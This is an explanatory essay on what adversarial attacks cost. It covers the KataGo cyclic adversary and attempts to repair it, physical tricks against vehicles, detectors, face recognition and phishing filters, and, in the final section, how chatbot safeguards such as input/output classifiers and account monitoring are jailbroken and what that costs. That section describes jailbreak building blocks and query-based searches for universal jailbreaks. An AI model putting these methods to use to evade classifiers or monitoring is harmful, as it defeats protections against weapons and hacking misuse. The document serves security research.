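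Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary took 14 per cent as much compute as training KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, later lowered this to 10 per cent because their estimate of KataGo's training compute was higher. When the adversary had used only a little over half of its training compute, it won 94 per cent of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

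### The cyclic weakness

The successful attack depends on KataGo forming a ring-shaped group. The adversary places a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that eventually join in a loop. The adversary then builds a second ring around the outside, and if KataGo does not respond in time, the adversary captures the whole loop.

In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 per cent before the tenth move. The adversary began the small group on move 20 and started to encircle KataGo's stones on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved them with a simple move that, according to the analysis, even someone with a few months' experience might find. In these games, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99 per cent until it collapses shortly before the capture, often just one move before.

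Ring-shaped groups are rare in normal play, so KataGo's training included few of them. Wu has suggested that the network uses a local method to judge whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. Wang and colleagues found some support for a specific fault of this kind by comparing pairs of positions that were almost identical, except that a changed stone broke the ring in one of them. The change hardly affected the true state of the game, but it greatly altered KataGo's evaluation, and the differences inside the network were mostly in a few channels of one layer.

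The adversary is otherwise a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a novice and one of the researchers, beat it by 36.5 points with one colour and 65.5 with the other. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It loses to people because it plays only to set up the trap. It gives away most of the board, and a human escapes by capturing the small inner group or connecting the ring to safety. The human games were not quite a fair test, because the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies.

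A novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every human who plays it conventionally. The weaker side wins by avoiding the kind of game the stronger side prepared for, much as in Arreguín-Toft's opposite-approach wars.

### Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers, studied the adversary's game records and then used the method himself. American Go E-Journal's *Man beats machine in human victory over AI* (February 2023), relaying a *Financial Times* report, placed him one level below the top amateur ranking. He won 14 of 15 games, and Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reported that he had no further computer help.

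Pelrine's opponent was JBXKata005, a customised KataGo run on KGS by someone outside the project, and the strongest program available there at the time. He also beat it after giving it three, five and then nine extra stones at the start. With a nine-stone advantage, a human professional would be almost certain to beat anyone.

Pelrine won one game each against KataGo and Leela Zero, with both programs using 100,000 visits per move. Other players used the method against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, which belongs to the Chinese company Tencent and is not open to inspection. The computer adversary transferred much less well, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo without retraining. Those results are remarkable for a program at beginner level, but far below its results against KataGo. A person who understands the idea of the ring can adapt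 it to a new opponent, while the adversary had learned how one particular network replies.

### The cost of finding the attack and of reusing it

Training the cyclic adversary took the equivalent of about 2,223 days, or six years, on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor. At an assumed rental price of $1 an hour, that would cost about $53,000. The figure excludes any failed runs and the time of eleven researchers, several of them machine learning specialists. People had also practised against KataGo and used it to analyse games for about three years, and nobody is known to have exploited the flaw in that time.

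Pelrine needed game records, practice and an opponent. Carrying out the attack took almost no money or computing power, and he had no access to the neural network of the program he beat on KGS. But the attack did take skill, because the attacker has to build the inner group, keep the outer ring intact and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. "Amateur" here means a very strong player without professional status, so his results do not show that a beginner could do the same.

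### Three attempts at repair

In December 2022 Wu began to repair KataGo by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against repaired versions, using another 1,155 processor-days, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits per move with a slightly different ring.

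Tseng and colleagues tested this repair at a later stage and added two of their own. Several of them had worked on the first attack, and several worked at FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the leaderboard of chatbot safeguards. The table gives the results of their new attacks. The compute column includes all the compute used to produce an adversary, including the compute used for the earlier adversary it started from.

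| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits per move | Attack's win rate | Attack compute as share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
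| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Different type of network | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

By December 2023, KataGo had been training on attack positions for a year. One new attack against it, the "gift" attack, works without a ring of stones. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and needs to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. The attack's success rate falls quickly as KataGo searches more deeply.

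In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and the new cyclic attack to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 per cent. Tseng and colleagues responded with an adversary that builds a larger, oblong ring. Training it took 293 extra processor-days, less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train the network it beat. It took so little because it started from an older adversary, so an attacker who keeps old attacks needs much less compute to find the next one.

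For the second repair, the researchers trained a KataGo network against the current adversary, trained a new adversary against the result, and repeated the cycle nine times. The final network beat the eight adversaries it had trained against. But with 4,096 visits of search, it lost 59 per cent of games to the ninth, which it had not met in training. It also lost to adversaries trained without access to the intermediate versions, but only when it searched little. One of these won 81 per cent of games when the network used 512 visits, but 4 per cent when it used 4,096.

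In this experiment, training the nine attacks took 5,114 processor-days, about 18 times the 282 needed to train the nine defences. A defender can therefore block a known attack with much less computation than it took to find, but must either do the computation to find the next attack itself or wait until someone uses it.

KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches. If that design caused the flaw, a vision transformer might avoid it, because it can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch. With a large amount of search, it won two of three games against professionals, but it also misjudged rings. In one small position that Black was winning, it gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning, and moving a single stone to break the ring cut this to 1.7 per cent. The researchers now suspect that self-play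 training causes the flaw, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore such positions.

The adversary that attacked the transformer used more than four times as much training compute in total as its victim, partly because the victim had trained only briefly. The retraining alone took 73 per cent as much compute as training the victim. The experiment shows that changing the architecture did not remove the flaw, but not that a small attacker could defeat a large defender.

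### How far the repairs helped

None of the three defences stopped new attacks, but they made some attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, the best published attack won 97 per cent of games against the 2022 network and 75 per cent against the May 2024 network. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that retraining an attack against a repaired network took more compute for each gain in win rate. They thought that, with much more adversarial training, KataGo might eventually take too much compute to exploit.

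The repairs also made the attacks harder for humans, though unevenly. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce one of the newer cyclic attacks against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. He succeeded with the larger ring on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. He made the gift attack work against KataGo with a single visit per move, but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512. The transformer was the easiest to beat, even at 65,536 visits.

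Most of the attacks that replaced a blocked one were new versions of the ring, so blocking an attack mainly forced the attacker to make a small change. A person who can defend against one ring can almost certainly defend against them all, but KataGo had to learn them nearly one at a time. A defence's record against old attacks is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against an adaptive attack, in Go as with language models. Tseng and colleagues still think a complete defence may be possible if researchers can generate a large and varied enough set of training attacks.

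All of these results concern networks released up to May 2024. The KataGo project began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack them, so the win rates they report do not measure how well the attacks work on later versions.

### Whether a frozen opponent is realistic

The cyclic adversary needed about a million training games against a fixed opponent that it could play without limit. A company that runs a closed service could limit the number of games, ban suspicious accounts or update its program in the meantime. KataGo's history partly supports this objection, because each time Wu trained the program on a known attack, that attack soon stopped working.

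KataGo is free to download, so an attacker can keep a private copy that never changes and play against it indefinitely. Ordinary updates to KataGo did not help much. Tseng and colleagues tested one of the newer cyclic adversaries against networks of the same design from several months of releases, and it beat every one released before Wu trained KataGo on that adversary's positions.

Unlimited rematches also matter only for discovering an attack. Over a handful of games, Pelrine beat a program that other people ran, and other players beat FineArt, which they could not download. The million games used to find the attack had already been played on someone else's computers. A closed service can make attacks on it harder to discover by limiting rematches, but this gives little protection if the service shares a weakness with a program that anyone can copy.

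The objection is strongest when the defender keeps learning during the attack. Tseng and colleagues propose defences that would update the victim as an adversary probes it, but they did not test any.

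## Simple tricks against vehicles, cameras and phishing filters

In much academic research on fooling AI systems, as in the first attacks on KataGo, researchers use a computer to search for inputs that a particular model will get wrong. People outside the laboratory have needed no computation against the model to stop driverless cars with traffic cones, hide from a detector under a cardboard box, or get past a phishing detector with blurred logos.

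### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. Let *x* be a photograph, *f*(*x*) the label the model gives it and *y* the correct label. The attacker looks for a change *δ* that alters no pixel by more than a small limit *ε* but makes *f*(*x* + *δ*) differ from *y*.

The usual way to find the change is to compute a gradient, which shows how the model's error would respond to a small change in each pixel. In the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, the attacker moves every pixel by *ε* in whichever direction increases the error *L*:

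*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*)

Many tiny changes can together have a large effect. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image by a weight and adds up the results. If a typical weight has size 0.05, changing every number by 0.01 in the right direction moves the total by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.05, or about 1.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.03.

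An attacker needs a copy of the model (white-box access) to compute the gradient exactly. An attacker without a copy (black-box access) can train a substitute model and hope that whatever fools the substitute also fools the target. To fool a camera, the attacker also has to produce the pattern physically, for example as a printed patch. Researchers have 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern that made a vision program label it a rifle.

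### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In July 2023, activists from the group Safe Street Rebel placed traffic cones on the hoods of driverless taxis in San Francisco. The cars belonged to Waymo and Cruise, which had fitted them with cameras, radar and laser sensors. A car with a cone on its hood switched on its hazard lights and stayed where it was until someone removed the cone.

The attack required one traffic cone and a few seconds beside a stationary car. The activists did not need to understand the software, but they had to be there and risked arrest. Each cone stopped one car for a short time. The group wanted publicity before a state commission voted on whether the two companies could expand their paid services. It got publicity, but the commission approved the expansion that August.

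Waymo called the protest vandalism and said it would report interference to the police. The problem would be hard to fix in software, because a car should stop when something may be blocking its sensors. Teaching it to keep driving with an object on its hood could be more dangerous than the delay. The companies can instead reduce the harm by sending staff to clear cars quickly and by pressing for penalties.

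### Marines under a cardboard box

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, describes in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) how eight US Marines defeated a detection system developed for DARPA, the US military's research agency. For six days the Marines walked around in front of the system while engineers trained it to detect people. On the seventh day they tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

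The materials cost almost nothing. The Marines had an advantage over strangers because they had spent six days as the training subjects and knew what the system had been trained on. They used movements and shapes unlike its training data, which is also how the ring attack works in Go. A human guard would probably have noticed a cardboard box moving across open ground.

Scharre heard the story from a DARPA official. It concerns a prototype and includes no error rates or technical description, so it illustrates a kind of failure but is weak evidence of how often finished systems fail. He does not mention a fix. Engineers could add somersaults and boxes to the training data, but the next group of Marines could try something else. A second type of sensor, such as one for heat or movement, might have detected some of the Marines.

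### A tax fraud with bought photographs

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a fraud against a Shanghai government tax service that checked users' identities by face recognition. Two men bought other people's biometric data and animated high-resolution photographs so that the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. According to Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China*, the movements were presumably meant to pass a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS entry, describes how the men then used a virtual camera app to feed the video to the face-recognition service. Once inside the tax system, they issued false invoices.

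The two men began in 2018 and collected $77 million, according to AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023). Biometric Update gives the figure as 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million. If that sum is the total on the invoices, the men's profit may have been much smaller. The authorities prosecuted both men.

It is not known how much the men spent, but *The Living Dead*, a 2023 presentation at the Black Hat security conference, lists black-market prices for similar tools. A set of identity photographs cost $5, a phone with modified software $250, and a tutorial with animation software $300. Someone who bought one of each would pay $555, and each further identity would cost $5. Others had already developed the attack, so these prices indicate its deployment cost but not its discovery cost.

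AVID files the case under adversarial examples, although none of these accounts mentions a pattern computed to mislead the model. The face in the video belonged to the person whose identity the men had stolen, so the system may have matched it correctly, but it wrongly accepted the video as coming from a live camera. Raff, Benaroch and Farris suggest in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that the tax office could have required users to register in person and then issued them a cryptographic key for signing in. They do not say what the office changed.

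MITRE later added a similar attack on mobile phone identity checks to ATLAS. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* reports that iProov developed the attack as a test, using software to replace the live camera feed. iProov sells identity checks, so it has an interest in publicising the danger.

A cruder trick worked on a less important system in 2025, when local government employees in Wenzhou, China, wore printed masks of absent colleagues' faces to clock them in on a face-recognition attendance system, according to OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025). Ordinary surveillance cameras recorded them doing it. The OECD's summary is AI-generated and gives no sign that the system was heavily defended.

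### Phishing pages with altered logos

A phishing page imitates a trusted website to steal passwords or other data. Security companies block known phishing pages by address, but this misses new pages, so some also use deep learning to check whether a page looks like a well-known brand's website.

Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe how one commercial detector works. It classes a page as legitimate if it is identical to a brand's known website, as phishing if it strongly resembles one without being identical, and as harmless if the resemblance is weak. A human analyst reviews pages between strong and weak resemblance, and the company uses the results to improve the detector. Lowering the threshold for blocking would catch more phishing but also block more honest websites.

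Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, obtained data from a detector of this type. In July 2022 alone it produced about 9,000 uncertain cases that experts had to check. The vast majority looked unlike anything in the training data. The researchers then examined a smaller set of 100 evasive pages, and a copy of the ATLAS entry on PromptRiskDB lists the tricks they found:

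| Trick | Count |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |
| Other tricks, such as background patterns | 27 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several tricks. A person can make most of these changes in minutes with ordinary image software. The entry doesn't list a monetary cost.

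The tricks evaded the model that compares appearances, but PromptRiskDB notes that other components of the detection system still worked. Draganovic and colleagues, by contrast, studied pages that a commercial detector had failed to block. They showed such pages to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Some well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised others as phishing. The attacker therefore has to fool both the filter and the user, and a logo distorted enough to evade the filter may also warn the user.

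*A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues) examines phishing emails that evaded every security layer at five companies over ten months. Employees had recognised and reported all of them, so the sample leaves out any email that fooled everyone who received it.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for attacks on systems that detect network intrusions, citing the earlier work and reporting no new search. Absence from the database is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because the victim of a successful one may have no reason to suspect it.

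The phishing sample has the same limitation, because it came from cases in which the detector was uncertain. If an attacker had computed a change that made the detector confident a page was harmless, that page would not have been in the sample. The sample shows that simple tricks are common, but it does not rule out more sophisticated ones. The researchers answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

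A 2021 contest gives better evidence that expertise can replace computation. Entrants had to alter phishing pages to evade a detector whose workings they could not see, using as few queries as possible. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* reports that the top three teams all scored the maximum of 70, using 320, 343 and 608 queries. The organisers, who had some knowledge of the system, had needed about 5,000 in their own test. One entrant made 110,222 queries and scored 3. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. The first-placed team was the last to submit, so achieving a low query count may take many hours of work.

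Simple and computed attacks also overlap. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file, keeps the best one and repeats. This can produce an adversarial example much as a gradient attack does, but with guesses instead of a calculated gradient. The attacker needs feedback from the detector. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook's spam filter reduces such feedback by combining several layers and delaying the result. Its first layers are meant to stop attackers who send large numbers of queries.

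Microsoft's red team reached a similar conclusion about chatbots and other generative systems. One of the eight lessons in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is that breaking an AI system does not require computing gradients. In one test, the team got an image-reading model to produce harmful content by writing the instructions on the image. In another, it exploited an ordinary software flaw outside the model, in an outdated video-processing component. Another lesson is that testers should consider the whole system. These were authorised tests, so they are weaker evidence of what criminals use.

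### RAND's tests of computed camouflage

In principle, an army could use adversarial examples to hide vehicles from an enemy's AI. The RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) examined whether such attacks would be practical, considering aerial cameras, radar and intercepted speech. It left out decoys. It also left out attacks that alter data inside the military's network, because someone with that access could do more damage in other ways.

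In a test on small images, an attack greatly reduced a classifier's accuracy even when the attacker didn't know the target model. A white-box attack, which uses full knowledge of the model, reduced accuracy from 73 to 8 per cent. An attacker who had to guess the model's design and collect separate training data still reduced it to 18 per cent. The RAND team cautions that results will vary between models.

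The attack was much harder to carry out physically. The team filmed a Jeep from a drone and tried to hide it from three detection models with printed patches, assuming an attacker with complete knowledge of the models. Patches added digitally reduced detection to nearly zero. Printed patches interfered with detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Surveillance aircraft fly far higher, and the team estimates that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at that altitude. A moving vehicle cannot carry one that large, and the attacker does not control the camera's angle or distance.

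Zhang and colleagues add that in video at 30 frames a second, even a patch that worked on 99 per cent of frames would reveal the vehicle about every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. But those frames are almost identical, so a patch that works on one will probably work on the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for longer.

The finding that cheaper methods often work better comes mainly from the speech tests. The team measured how often a program correctly identified Mandarin speakers after different changes to the recording:

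| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed adversarial noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Reducing the sampling rate by 10 per cent made identification much worse, although people could not hear the difference. The comparison is unfair to the computed attack, however, because it was designed to fool programs that transcribe speech, which it can do every time if the attacker controls the digital recording. The study also cites a newer computed attack, designed for speaker recognition, that succeeded in 70 to 100 per cent of over-the-air tests, though such tests usually take place in quiet rooms.

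Simple tricks did not always last either. In a radar simulation, placing a small metal reflector on each vehicle reduced a detection score from 57 to 32, but retraining the detector restored it to 56. A bright reflection also attracts attention. A defender could train a speech program on recordings with several sampling rates.

RAND recommends combining different sensors, since a printed patch does not fool radar. Combining them badly can be dangerous. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software kept reclassifying her and discarded her earlier movements each time. RAND concludes that a simple majority vote between sensors may not be enough. It rated computed camouflage impractical in 2022, but that rating covers only attempts to hide, and RAND expected attacks to improve.

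### When a robust model is worth its cost

A robust model is hard for an attacker to subvert. Developers usually make a model robust by training it on adversarial examples. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies do not need a robust model. Robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

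They use a simple calculation to work out when robustness is worthwhile. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. The calculation assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model errs on attacks as often as on other inputs. If all errors are equally harmful and robust training costs nothing extra, robustness is worthwhile only when *z* is less than *pA*. If the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be more than 94.05 per cent accurate.

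The result changes greatly if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary error. If it costs *r* times as much, the same reasoning gives a break-even loss of

*z* = *rpA* / (1 − *p* + *rp*)

With *r* at 100 and *p* still at 1 per cent, robustness would be worthwhile even if accuracy fell from 95 to about 47 per cent. If only one input in 100,000 is an attack, the acceptable loss is less than a tenth of a percentage point. Companies rarely know either number well. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, and they base their own estimates of attack rates on judgement. They recommend auditing a random sample of predictions, which would at least give a bound on *p*.

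Their argument fits the tax fraud well, since the weakness was the camera feed and a signing key would have helped more than a better face model. It also fits the cones, since it was reasonable for the cars to stop. The phishing case supports it as long as the other layers work, although the company has to pay people to review thousands of pages a month. Many demonstrated attacks also never become common because they are unprofitable, as Florêncio and Herley's account of online crime predicts.

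The Marines example is harder to reconcile with Raff and colleagues' advice. Training against tiny pixel changes would not have helped the detector recognise a person in a box, so robustness in that narrow sense was unnecessary. But the detector did need to cope with people trying to deceive it, and Raff and colleagues make an exception for governments because hostile states have the resources to try many kinds of attack. They also make exceptions for suppliers whose models other companies build on and for organisations, such as banks, where a successful attack would pay very well.

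Raff and colleagues also describe a commercial case in which robust methods were among the few workable fixes. Researchers found text that the antivirus product Cylance associated with harmless programs. When they added this text to malicious files, Cylance accepted the files. Anyone can buy antivirus software and study it at home, so the company could not protect the model by limiting access. Raff and colleagues expect more companies to face this problem eventually, because attacking the model itself may become the easiest option left as ordinary security improves.

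## The price of getting past chatbot safeguards

A company that sells a chatbot to the public can't keep attackers away from it, because anyone with an account can type whatever they like. It can only make a successful attack take more time or money. Anthropic, FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, have tried to measure how much a successful attack takes. Their figures range from ten minutes of an expert's time to thousands of hours, and from $58 in fees to more than $14,000. Some of the spread comes from differences between safeguards, but much of it depends on which parts of the attacker's effort each figure includes.

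### How Constitutional Classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a defence that Anthropic built against universal jailbreaks. One classifier checks what the user sends, and another checks what the model writes. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of school chemistry and household chemicals but forbids help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. Listing permitted content keeps the classifiers from blocking everything that mentions chemistry.

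Anthropic uses the list to produce training examples:

1. A language model that has had no training in refusal writes requests in every category, both harmful and harmless, and then answers them.
2. Software translates and rephrases these examples and wraps them in known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifiers see the same content in many forms.
3. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks invents new ones, which join the training data.
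4. Researchers add a large stock of harmless text, so that the classifiers learn to leave ordinary conversations alone.

To cover a new danger, Anthropic edits the list and generates new examples.

The input classifier judges the user's whole message. It also blocks attempts to agree on a code that would make the answer unreadable to anyone who had not seen the question. The output classifier works while the model is still writing. After each token, which is a word or part of one, it estimates the probability *p* that the complete answer will be harmful. In one of the two designs that Sharma and colleagues consider, the score is the highest estimate so far:

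score after token *t* = max(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₜ)

When the score passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Using the maximum score makes sense because the user has already seen any harmful text that came earlier, even if the answer ends harmlessly.

An attacker therefore has to get a request past the input classifier, get the model to answer, and get the answer past the output classifier. A disguise that helps with one step may not help with the others. If scrambling a question gets it past the input classifier, the model may still reply in plain language that the output classifier recognises.

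In automated tests on jailbreaks not used in training, a model without classifiers refused 14 per cent of attempts, while one with classifiers refused more than 95 per cent. The classifiers led the system to refuse 38 more of every 10,000 ordinary requests and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

### Thousands of hours of human attempts

Before building that version, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that they spent at least 3,000 hours trying, and probably closer to 4,700.

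No participant got answers to all ten questions, even when graders required only half the detail an unprotected model would give. When graders required about as much detail as an unprotected model gives, none got answers to more than six. One report looked like a success until Anthropic traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which kept displaying up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The attack bypassed the classifier rather than fooling it, since the classifier had recognised the harmful text.

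The prototype refused many more requests than later versions. The 0.38-point figure is for the later version, which faced automated attacks instead of paid humans. The two results come from different systems, so they do not show that one system achieved both.

In a separate public test in 2025, people spent more than 3,700 hours attacking the classifiers and found only one fully successful attack, according to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026). At an assumed $50 an hour, that labour would cost more than $185,000. This total measures how well the system withstood a crowd, and a skilled attacker would probably pay much less, because most of the hours came from people who failed.

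Anthropic has since changed the design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses two stages of classification and adds probes, which detect harmful content from a model's internal activity instead of its text. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, described in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or hacking, and only conversations that do go to a slower model, which reasons about whether to block the answer. On a deliberately difficult test set, the combined system caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous biology cases but only 80.6 per cent of the cybersecurity ones.

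### Cheap queries and expensive accounts

In February 2026 AISI reported that automated attacks had found universal jailbreaks of two deployed classifiers, using about $330 worth of queries on Anthropic's and $210 on OpenAI's.

Those query bills leave out nearly all the effort. The attack took months of research, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. If two people each earning $10,000 a month had worked on it for three months, their pay would have totaled $60,000, about 180 times the larger query bill. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to resist people with less skill, less time and fewer queries than AISI had.

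The attacks also needed about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's. AISI sent them from accounts exempt from bans. The companies would probably have closed ordinary accounts after repeated alarms.

Banning accounts would make the attack much more expensive. Each query against Anthropic's system cost about a twentieth of a cent. If a quarter of the queries had triggered the classifier and Anthropic had banned each account after 100 triggers, the search would have used up 1,650 accounts. At $5 each, the accounts would cost $8,250, or 25 times as much as the queries. The attacker would also have to keep the company from noticing that 1,650 accounts were sending similar messages.

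A classifier that judges each request separately cannot use this information, since it treats the 500,000th attempt like the first. AISI therefore recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests. It doubts that better classifiers alone would stop attacks of this type. Both companies have added protections against this particular attack.

OpenAI already reviews, sometimes by hand, accounts that set off its monitoring too often. It may then limit what the account can do, make the owner apply for vetted access, or ban the account. Many people reach OpenAI's models through another company's app, so OpenAI lets that company give each user an identifier. OpenAI can then act against one person without cutting off the whole app. It concedes that judging accounts is coarse, because legitimate security researchers can look like attackers.

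Monitoring mainly makes it harder to discover a new jailbreak. Someone who copies a finished one doesn't need to send half a million queries, and a single harmful question may attract no attention. Longer projects are harder to hide because each exchange gives the company another chance to notice, and OpenAI expects a serious cyberattack to need dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model.

Long projects are also why companies worry most about universal jailbreaks. If a jailbreak works on 90 per cent of requests and a project needs 50 answers in a row, the chance of getting all 50 without a refusal is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. At 99 per cent, it rises to about 61 per cent. Retrying after a refusal improves these odds, but each retry takes time and may set off another alarm.

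### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) prices a much simpler attack that doesn't adjust to the target.

The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly by adapting ideas from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example inside a fictional document. Another 21 add something, such as an invented persona, to make the model more compliant, 17 change the form of the text, and six are follow-up messages. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. For the test, software drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled 500 more.

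The test set contained 360 harmful requests, with 72 in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half asked for technical information with little legitimate use and gave no motive, while the other half openly stated a harmful aim.

Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested them in three rounds. A combination first had to work on four of eight requests in an area, then on half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 54 of all 72. A combination that passed the last round counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and area. An answer counted as a success only if automated graders found that it complied, stayed on topic and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist.

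The team tested Gemini in the week of 29 June 2026 and the other three models in the week of 13 July:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

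On Grok, 77 per cent of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one area, compared with 6 per cent of the random ones. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random attacks, but more efficiently. Across the ten combinations of area and weaker model, the two methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, so expert attacks nearly always did well where random ones did.

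The previous Claude and GPT models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also yielded no universal jailbreaks. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer Grok model did no better in the other four areas.

### What the dollar figures include

The $58 is the total bill for random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The figures imply that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. A criminal needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate what it would cost to try combinations one at a time and stop at the first that works. In outline, the cost is

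price per request × combinations tried × requests per combination

with an upward correction when many of the successful combinations are near-copies of each other. The attacker tests each combination on eight requests and gives only the promising ones a full test of 103. If a fifth of them look promising, the average falls from 103 requests to 8 + 0.2 × 95 = 27.

By the one-at-a-time estimate, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok, depending on the area, and $307 to $581 on Gemini, excluding biology. An attacker who skips the quick check pays $719 to $954 on Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini. The ranking of the models stays the same, but the prices vary by a factor of ten or more with the attacker's method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* uses the simple average to put the price of a hacking jailbreak on Grok at $24, compared with $206 by the one-at-a-time estimate.

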